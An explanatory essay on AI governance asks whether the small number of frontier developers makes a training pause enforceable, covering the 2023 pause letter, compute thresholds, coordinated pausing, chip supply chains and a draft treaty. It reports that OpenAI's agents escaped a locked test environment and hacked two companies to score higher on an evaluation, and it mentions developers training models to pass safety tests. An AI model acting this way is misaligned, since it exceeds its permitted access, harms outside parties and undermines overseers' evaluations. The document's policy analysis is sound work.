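# Does a small number of frontier AI developers make a pause enforceable?

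## The 2023 pause letter and what enforcing it would have required

A pause is a temporary halt to training AI systems above a stated level. The best-known call for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from new technologies since 2014. The letter appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable publicly available language model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but no leading company stopped training. People have argued since then about whether anyone could enforce such a pause, and whether it helps that few organisations can train systems above that level.

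### The letter and its fate

The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to step in with a moratorium, which here means a government-imposed halt with or without an end date.

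The signatories asked for less than the letter's reputation suggests. Existing systems could stay in use, and laboratories could go on making them safer and more accurate. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They also wanted new regulators to track "large pools of computational capability", which is the closest the letter comes to a method of enforcement. Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories wanted a verifiable pause but did not explain how verification would work.

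Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter at an MIT event in April. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted his complaint that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, although an earlier draft of the letter had claimed that it was. So OpenAI seems to have been doing roughly what the signatories wanted for a while, without having agreed to anything. But it had not stopped development work. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* quotes him as saying "We are doing other things on top of GPT-4", and he thought some of those things raised safety issues that the letter ignored.

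Google, meanwhile, was training the kind of system the signatories had in mind. In May 2023, less than two months into the proposed six-month pause, Google (2023) announced that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training". The research group Epoch AI later estimated that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest first-generation model, took more than twice as much computation to train as GPT-4.

When the six months ran out in September, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and Gizmodo observed that progress had only accelerated. Half a year later, the institute's own retrospective, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), acknowledged that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up. By then, President Biden had signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed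 the Bletchley Declaration on safe AI development, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act, but none of them had imposed a moratorium.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The developer then does a lighter round of training, called post-training, to turn the raw model into a usable assistant or teach it to reason at greater length. Inference is running the model once training is over, for instance to answer a question.

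The usual measure of all this work is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which the podcast episode AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) explains as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. The total number of operations that go into training a model is its training compute. For language models, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text × passes through the data

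The six comes from two steps in training. Passing one piece of text forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If a developer keeps the model's size secret, analysts can instead multiply the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the run, then reduce the result, because large runs typically achieve only 30 to 50% of that speed.

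OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch AI's guide lists this estimate as an example of its "speculative" grade, for which the 90% interval extends by a factor of about 31 in either direction. A law that used GPT-4's compute as a threshold would have to specify a number, and GPT-4's actual compute might be some way above or below it.

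Training needs many chips at once because it involves so many operations. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that analysts commonly use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training. At 40% of that speed, a single chip would need about 1,700 years to perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The original run took 90 to 100 days, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, and finishing in 95 days would take about 6,400 H100s. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, since each adjustment of the parameters depends on the work of all of them. Large-scale AI work therefore often uses thousands of specialised chips in one high-performance cluster, in a large data centre that needs a lot of power, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial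 Intelligence*.

Inference takes much less compute than training, at least per use. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, is an open-weight model from Meta, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it. It has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Producing one token, a fragment of a word, takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP. The training run used as much compute as 47 billion such answers. In a compressed format the whole model fits on a single server with eight H100s, which is enough for someone who wants only one working copy. A company with millions of users needs many servers, but each can answer different users independently.

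The 2023 signatories asked only for a restriction on training, which would not have stopped people from running existing models or improving their results. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, noted in the week of the letter that Meta's LLaMA model had leaked within days of its release and that a skilled user could run it on a single computer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes how developers get better results from a trained model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, and suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat the ability to restrict training, inference and post-training as separate capacities, and point out that governments would have to concentrate on inference once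 dangerous systems exist.

### What enforcement consists of

A pause is enforceable if someone can identify everyone able to break it, notice a breach in time, and stop the breach. The letter's history shows what each task would have involved.

Identifying the developers a pause must cover means listing every laboratory that could break it, even one with no wish to, because its wishes may change. But "more powerful than GPT-4" is a poor test of who could, since nobody can measure a model's power before it exists. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which describes the developers concerned as "a very small pool of actors", argues that total computation is a good proxy for power. A pause could therefore apply to training runs above a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. The list would then consist of whoever can assemble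 the chips, money and staff for a run of that size, and a regulator could begin to draw it up before any run had started.

To enforce a pause, inspectors would have to detect a forbidden training run before it finished. If a run takes 95 days, an inspector who hears of it in the fourth month finds a finished model, which its owner can copy and move elsewhere. In 2023, the public relied on companies to disclose what they were training. By Altman's account, the letter's drafters had believed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and the public learned that it wasn't because he said so. The public learned that Gemini was in training because Google announced it at a product event. A company under a ban would have a strong reason not to disclose a run, and nobody outside had the means to check.

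Someone must then be able and willing to act on what they find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes that when all the chips sit in a monitored facility, an operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. Deciding to cut the power is a separate problem. The paper deliberately ends at detection and leaves open what response should follow and what would make that response a deterrent. It divides an international agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them and penalises violations, and the technical means of verifying compliance. The 2023 letter outlined a rule, but its signatories could only hope that governments would step in to enforce it and ask that somebody build the technical means.

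Who enforces a pause depends on the kind of arrangement. The letter first proposed a voluntary agreement, in which companies make promises to one another. A company that breaks its promise risks public criticism, and its rivals may resume training, but they have no right to enter its data centre or switch anything off.

National law lets a government demand records, send inspectors, levy fines and obtain court orders within its own borders. So far, rules based on compute thresholds have imposed duties on developers who cross them, but have not banned crossing them. Ansari explains that under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. President Biden's executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it.

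An international agreement could cover more countries than a national law, but no single authority could compel them all to comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed draft. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers the creation of AI far beyond human ability likely to end in human extinction. In their plan, the United States and China lead a coalition and each verifies the other's compliance for itself. Members put pressure on holdouts, the capable states or developers that refuse to join or later leave, starting with sanctions and going as far as disrupting their projects. They argue for going beyond national law because they estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six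 months. They estimate that a halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025 by people who favour a halt.

### Where the line could go

In March 2023, "more powerful than GPT-4" set a fixed capability threshold. That threshold was also the frontier, since no public model was better, and the signatories evidently thought anything beyond it was too risky to build without further safeguards. The fixed level, the frontier and the point of unacceptable risk no longer coincide, so anyone drafting a halt today would have to choose among them.

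Developers keep finding better methods, known collectively as algorithmic progress, that let them reach the same capability with less training compute. A fixed limit at GPT-4's training compute would therefore eventually allow models more capable than GPT-4. The available hardware has also grown. Lee calculated that by December 2025 one Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could have carried out 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month.

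If the limit is set at the current frontier, nobody may train a model more capable than the best one that exists when the halt begins. The limit rises with each new release until that day, then stays fixed and becomes outdated like any other fixed limit.

Most advocates of a halt would set the line at the level they judge dangerous. A 2025 statement that the AI Safety Newsletter compared with the pause letter, for example, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so, but it gave no numerical threshold. Proposed thresholds vary widely. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they choose a cautious 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. Koopmanschap and Barten collected four proposals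 that name a prohibition line in total training compute. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousandfold spread among people who broadly agree about the danger.

The number of organisations a pause has to bind depends on its compute threshold. On a list Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025, twelve developers had trained a model with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, around half of GPT-4's compute. Only two, xAI and Anthropic, had a model with a numerical estimate above 10^26, though several models from OpenAI and Google had no numerical estimate. No model on the list had an estimate above 10^27. The gap between the number of models covered by a fixed threshold and by one that rises with the largest training run also widens over time. In the central projection of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the number of notable models above 10^26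 FLOP grows from one in February 2025 to more than 200 by the start of 2030, while only about 11 models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

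## The case that a small number of developers makes a halt enforceable

In the FAQ on its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called the developers "a very small pool of actors" to show how little the letter would restrict. It also gave two reasons to think that such a small group could keep to a pause. It believed that the leading laboratories would like to pause but kept training because they felt competitive pressure, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. It also thought six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. If both beliefs are right, a pause would need little enforcement.

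exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* quotes Michaël Trazzi, an activist who organised marches to AI companies' offices in 2026, as saying that once everyone has agreed to pause if the others do, "we can enforce this".

### What has to be true

The argument depends on five premises: few organisations can train models above the halt's threshold, outsiders know which ones they are, someone can monitor each of them, each will stop if it is sure the others are stopping, and newcomers need a long time to catch up.

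Frontier developers are few and well known, which makes it easier to identify who could break a pause. A regulator overseeing five companies can write to all of them in an afternoon. If there were five hundred, it would first have to find them, and it could never be certain that it had found them all.

Breaches are also easier to detect when there are few companies, because inspectors can learn where each one's data centres are and what its staff are working on. This was the least supported of the five premises. In 2023 the institute called for oversight of large pools of computation but said little else about how detection would work.

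If developers are willing to stop whenever their rivals do, force will seldom be needed to stop a breach. The institute thought they would be willing because nobody "wins" by building a system that might be uncontrollable. That gives a developer a reason to stop only if it believes its own next model might be uncontrollable. A developer that expects its next model to be safe and profitable has much to gain by continuing, especially if its rivals have stopped. Even a developer that would rather stop needs a way to check on the others, so this premise depends on the one about monitoring.

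New developers enter the field slowly, so the regulator's list of developers stays accurate during a pause. Governments also have time to act against a newcomer before it reaches the threshold the pause sets.

The institute cited the precedent of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Scientists had halted some of these experiments because of the possible hazards, and at the conference they agreed which to prohibit and how to do the rest safely. So a research community can halt its own work for a while, but no company was yet selling a product made with recombinant DNA, and the scientists who stopped were not giving up revenue or a lead over commercial rivals.

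### Coordinated pausing

In September 2023, as the letter's six months ran out, Alaga and Schuett set out in detail in *Coordinated pausing* how a group of developers might stop together. Both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In their scheme, developers carry on until a model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether it can do something like find security holes in software or help develop a biological weapon. Under the 2023 letter, everyone would have stopped at once, whatever their models could do.

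Under the scheme, developers or outside testers evaluate every frontier model. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, delays work on similar models and releases none of them. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and withholds related research, so that others cannot quickly build the same thing. Nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so participants would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models.

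The developer or an intermediary then tells the other developers about the failure, and they pause their own work on similar models. Meanwhile, the first developer isolates the failed model, investigates why it failed, and tries to make it safer. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

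The scheme does not define what counts as failing or what makes two models similar, and both gaps make it harder to enforce. A rival that wants to keep training can argue that its model is not similar because it has a different architecture or different training data, and the scheme provides no agreed measure to settle the dispute. A compute threshold is a cruder test, but it gives a specific number to check against.

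Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who does the enforcing. In the weakest, developers promise nothing. They publish their test results, and the public, the press and whistleblowers put pressure on any developer that should pause. This can work only if there are few enough developers for outsiders to follow each one, and if nearly all of them respond to the pressure. Alaga and Schuett warn that "a single developer who does not participate might be enough to cause severe harm", and they prefer any of the other versions.

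A second possibility is a contract in which developers agree to commission outside tests, pause when any member's model fails, watch one another, and pay a penalty for breaking the agreement. A small membership helps a great deal because each developer has to watch all the others. The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They would form six pairs, while twelve developers would form 66. But a company could decide to pay the penalty and keep training, and in many countries a court could not easily force it to stop. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign such a contract at all.

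Alaga and Schuett thought a mutual auditor was more promising. Every developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who tests all their models, tells the others when one fails, and decides when work may resume. Twelve developers would need only twelve contracts, so this version is easier to expand. It would still require the main competitors to join. A pause could cost a company billions of dollars, and Alaga and Schuett suspected that some would refuse to take that risk even if all their main rivals did. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation, ARC Evals, that seemed able to do the auditing.

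Finally, a law could require developers to run the tests and to pause, with a regulator to investigate, levy fines and approve the restart. Alaga and Schuett wanted governments to adopt such a law eventually. This version depends least on voluntary cooperation, since it also binds developers who never agreed to take part, at least within the country's borders. Having only a few developers may even do some harm here. Alaga and Schuett worried that developers would lobby for weak rules and that the regulator might end up serving the industry, and a few very large companies are well placed to bring about both.

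### The paper's doubts, and two tests of them

Alaga and Schuett concluded that the obstacles were probably surmountable, but they acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. They worried that a developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals or catch up with them. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests, or release a different version from the one the auditor saw; the version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined before its release was not the final one. And if a very profitable model emerged during a pause, the money might outweigh any damage to a company's reputation. They therefore expected that a pause would need legal force in the cases that mattered most. They also worried that competition law might forbid rivals to agree on a pause, a question that came under active discussion in 2026.

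They were less worried about China because they expected pauses to be short and American export controls to keep advanced chips scarce there. They also thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models, because those companies feared the Communist Party's reaction. The point about incentives now looks wrong. Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap with the American frontier by July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An agreement among American companies would now leave out some serious competitors.

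Two events in 2026 resembled the situation Alaga and Schuett had planned for. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a security evaluation. According to Axios, Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training. So one developer stopped when its systems did something dangerous, as the scheme would have required. But no contract or law obliged its competitors to stop as well, and no auditor had the authority to decide when OpenAI could start again.

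### Offers to stop if everyone else does

The premise that each developer will stop if the others do was largely a guess in 2023. By the summer of 2026, the heads of leading companies had made statements that could be used to test it.

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined. "I think so," he replied, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. That condition is very demanding, and his answer doesn't commit Google to a pause, since he was asked only what he would advocate.

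Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to the argument from small numbers. In a conversation with Hassabis that the World Economic Forum transcribed, he said he would like to slow down but could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, however, the matter would become "a question of competition between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. He was talking about slowing down, not halting, and he left out OpenAI, xAI and Meta. Still, he plainly thought that two developers whose leaders know each other could reach an agreement more easily than rival governments, provided that China was denied the chips to compete.

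In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its years-old promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop while its competitors pressed ahead.

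In June Anthropic published the most explicit conditional offer to pause so far. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark wrote that they expected the company to slow or temporarily stop its work if its rivals at the frontier did the same and could prove it. They wanted several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

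But Favaro and Clark doubted that having few developers makes them easy to monitor. They wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the lead. They also wrote that arms control treaties show verification is possible, but that those arrangements took decades to build. So the company that made the clearest offer also said that no one could yet meet its terms.

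OpenAI proposed an outside enforcer rather than offering to stop if its rivals did. In early June it argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Days later, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when one was needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

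In July, Hassabis also proposed a watchdog. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes an industry-funded body to which developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, the law would require models to pass them before being sold in the United States. This is close to Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, with a legal requirement added later. But the plan controls release, so a developer could keep training a model that it was not yet allowed to sell.

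Protesters tried to turn such statements into commitments. Trazzi's group marched in San Francisco in March and again in July. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, writes that their single demand was for every head of a major laboratory to publicly commit to pausing if every other major laboratory "credibly does the same". The demand is clever because it asks no laboratory to pause first. But this also means that a company can agree to it without having to pause as long as one rival refuses, and during that time an outsider cannot tell a sincere promise from an empty one.

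In late July, 1,224 people at frontier AI companies signed a statement saying that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. So people inside this small group of developers did not think its size had made a slowdown enforceable.

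### How long the pool stays small

Supporters of a pause reply that a halt need not include everyone at the start. If the United States and China both stopped, developers elsewhere would be some way behind, and the two governments could use that time to bring in other countries through sanctions or a share of the benefits. Even a halt that eventually failed would give safety researchers more time. Scher and colleagues guess that a US-China halt would last a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere.

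Supporters also expect that an accident could suddenly make governments willing to act. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Germany decided to close nuclear plants that supplied about a fifth of its electricity, and shut the last of them in 2023. This is good evidence that a government will close a large and useful industry. But Germany could close its plants whatever its neighbours did, whereas developers say they will pause only if their rivals do.

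In 2023, the Future of Life Institute argued in an FAQ that six months was too short for others to catch up with the leading developers, but it conceded that the coordination it hoped for would take longer. A pause long enough for that coordination might therefore also give others time to catch up.

A pause also leaves developers below the limit free to continue. They can train right up to the limit while chips and methods improve, so the pause gives them time to join the group that could break it. Epoch AI counted twelve developers with a model at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, which suggests how quickly such a group can grow. A regulator has to find each newcomer and watch its data centres, and all the existing members have to trust the newcomer before they will stop. The newcomer may also be subject to a government that never accepted the halt. The original few developers would need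 some way to bind newcomers before they reached the limit.

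## The case that control of chips matters more than the number of developers

A new frontier developer needs thousands of AI chips and has to buy or rent them from the same few companies that supply everyone else. Some researchers therefore want to enforce a pause by controlling chips. If governments tracked each chip from the factory to a data centre and checked how it was used there, a pause might remain enforceable even with many more developers.

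Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can control computing power more easily than the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled staff. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but they cannot copy a chip, so a government can count chips and keep them from a particular buyer. The paper compares the four inputs on how easily outsiders can detect them, measure them and exclude someone from them, and on how few companies supply them. Only computing power rates high on every criterion. The paper also counts tens of organisations at the frontier of AI development, but fewer than three suppliers at several critical steps of chip production. On those numbers, a regulator would have far fewer companies to watch if it monitored the suppliers instead of the developers.

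### The supply chain, link by link

The most advanced chips depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival could not replace ASML quickly. However, Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think other machines could also make high-end chips, but less efficiently.

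TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make logic chips, which do the arithmetic. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chip fabrication at about 90%. A logic chip for AI also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it running. Three companies make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC essentially controls this step too, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

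Chip design is more competitive than chip production. Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of the computing power that the main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures published by Voronoi. Google had about a fifth, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and China's Huawei about 3%. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that Nvidia had a share of over 90%, but they counted only data-centre graphics processors, which excludes Google's custom chips. Designers that take business from Nvidia still need someone to make their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

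The same four companies used only about 12% of advanced logic production, because phones, personal computers and networking equipment need advanced logic too. An inspector would therefore see mostly AI chips by tracking memory and packaging, but mostly other products by tracking logic wafers. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring all of these steps. They expect little disruption to the rest of the electronics industry, because an AI chip's large memory makes it easy to tell from a phone chip.

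Memory is now the tightest constraint on AI chip supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three memory makers have effectively sold out and that the shortage will probably last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML machines to equip them. So the industry is growing quickly, but mostly through the same suppliers.

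American export controls give some idea of how well governments can use these links. In December 2024, Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers. New controls then effectively closed the Chinese market. The United States could evidently cut off supply at this link, but Chinese buyers had reportedly stockpiled memory before it did. If governments negotiated a halt in public for months, buyers everywhere would have a similar chance to stockpile.

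### Who owns the chips

Controls on new chips do not change who owns the existing stock. Google has the largest share, equivalent to around five million H100s or about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, the five American companies with the largest data-centre fleets, together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from Epoch AI's figure of 63% for early 2024. More developers learned to train large models in those two years, which is good evidence that chip ownership can become more concentrated while the number of developers grows.

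Many developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. Together, these five leading developers were using roughly 30% of the world's stock, though the estimates are loose, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A new developer that rents from Amazon or Microsoft adds a customer to an existing data centre, so inspectors would have no new site to find.

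But many of the chip owners have a stake in a halt, because it would bind them as well as their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to both. A government therefore could not simply ask the owners to enforce a halt on their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly want to own more of their computing power, which would increase the number of owners.

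Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. That share still came to about a million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimates is enough to carry out dozens of training runs of GPT-4's size at once. Because the world's total stock is so large, even a small share of it can break a halt set at GPT-4's level. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many there are, not on their fraction of the total.

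The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia chips entered China through smuggling and other unofficial channels in 2024. Such imports could not close the gap with the American companies, but a GPT-4-sized training run needs only about 6,400 H100s. Epoch AI's data records who owns the chips, but an inspector would need to know where they are.

### A treaty built on chips

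The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows how a halt based on this supply chain might work. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, let officials examine its code and data, and then get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal unless the treaty's technical body made an exception for something like a medical system or a self-driving car.

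People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and had published the parameters of many of them, so no treaty could recall them all. But nobody could train one of these models further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Governments would also have to find the chips. Under the draft, any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the technical body. Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Large data centres could stay in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, imposed a modest version of registration by requiring companies to report the location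 and total computing power of large clusters.

Inspectors at each facility would check that the chips were not doing forbidden training. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator already inspects private businesses continuously, keeping two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

New chips would be monitored from the factory until they reached a registered data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Treaty members could usually buy chips from one another, but a sale of chipmaking equipment would need American and Chinese consent, because the buyer might build up its own industry and then leave the treaty. Countries outside the treaty could normally buy neither, which would give them a reason to join.

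Most of these rules would work the same way for five developers or five hundred. For example, inspectors could guard a data centre equally well whether it had one tenant or a hundred. But inspectors would have to approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can complete in about a week, so more developers would mean much more paperwork. Small clusters would probably also be much harder to find than large ones.

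### Where other proposals draw the line

This agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid anyone to repeat GPT-4's training run, which used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, the one with a limit of 10^25 would also forbid a repeat, but the two with a limit of 10^27 would allow a run almost 50 times the size of GPT-4's.

The uncertainty about GPT-4's compute matters most for the 10^25 FLOP limit. The 90% interval around Epoch AI's estimate runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the true figure could be above or below that limit. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is above the whole interval.

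A limit of 10^25 comes closest to what the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted. A limit of 10^27 would have stopped no model with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, so it would work more as a ceiling on future growth than as a halt.

A higher limit on training compute would make a treaty much easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s as the largest unregistered cluster partly because a cluster that size would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. By the same reasoning, a treaty could leave clusters of up to 160 H100s unregistered if the limit were 10^25, and up to 16,000 if it were 10^27. Inspectors would then need to look only for large data centres. But if better methods later made it possible to train a dangerous model with less than 10^27 FLOP, governments would have to lower the limit and find the smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit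 partly to allow for such progress.

### How the option could disappear

Governments may not want a halt now but may want one later. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, describes 15 developments, or pathways, that could make a halt impossible by then. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
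|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Governments lose track of existing chips; they cannot track new production | Chip owners defeat the monitoring |
| Compute thresholds | Algorithmic progress continues; new approaches, or longer reasoning by trained models, make large training runs less important | Developers can train across many separate sites; restrictions on research fail | None |
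| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate autonomously | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; states do not punish violations |

All five pathways in the first column involve methods or models, which people can copy, rather than a failure to control chips. Barnett warns that a very wide spread of chips might also be irreversible in practice. With enough political support, governments could still recover chips from hidden facilities, but they could not make a published method secret again.

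Governments could not reliably get rid of a dangerous model once it had been trained. Barnett points out that the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, and that ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A developer that deleted every copy could not prove it had done so. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few, so governments would have to monitor small clusters that they could previously have ignored. Control of chips is therefore far more useful before anyone has trained a dangerous model than afterwards.

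Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly, as one that could cause a catastrophe or substantially help someone build a model that could, or one that someone could modify to do either. He assumes that no existing model meets this definition, but by August 2026 that was open to dispute. Claude Mythos's skill at hacking and the escape of OpenAI's agents do not prove that any model meets it, but someone who thinks one does would conclude that part of the window has already closed.

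He doubts that governments will see a point of no return coming. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before it is trained, or how to measure whether a model could drive dangerous AI research by itself. The pathways also make one another worse. For example, a stock of hidden chips that is harmless today becomes more dangerous as developers learn to do more with each chip.

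Barnett concludes that governments should act early, with measures that cost fairly little. He wants them to track chips, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection, fund better monitoring technology, require developers to report what their models can do, and start talking to China. He also suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent chips over the internet instead. The number of developers could then keep growing while the chips stayed in a few large data centres.

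This is a reasonable case for precautions that impose little burden. It is less useful for judging how urgent they are, because if nobody can see the point of no return in advance, nobody can show that it is close or that it hasn't already passed. Barnett relies instead on trends such as smuggling and growing chip sales to smaller countries. The number of chips held by others can grow even as the five large American owners' share of the total rises, so that rising share is weaker counterevidence than it seems.

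### The need for American and Chinese agreement

A halt based on chips requires less of the developers but a great deal of two governments. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would make up the initial executive council, which could act only by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Each country could also hold up the other's lawful work, because either side's inspectors could refuse a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

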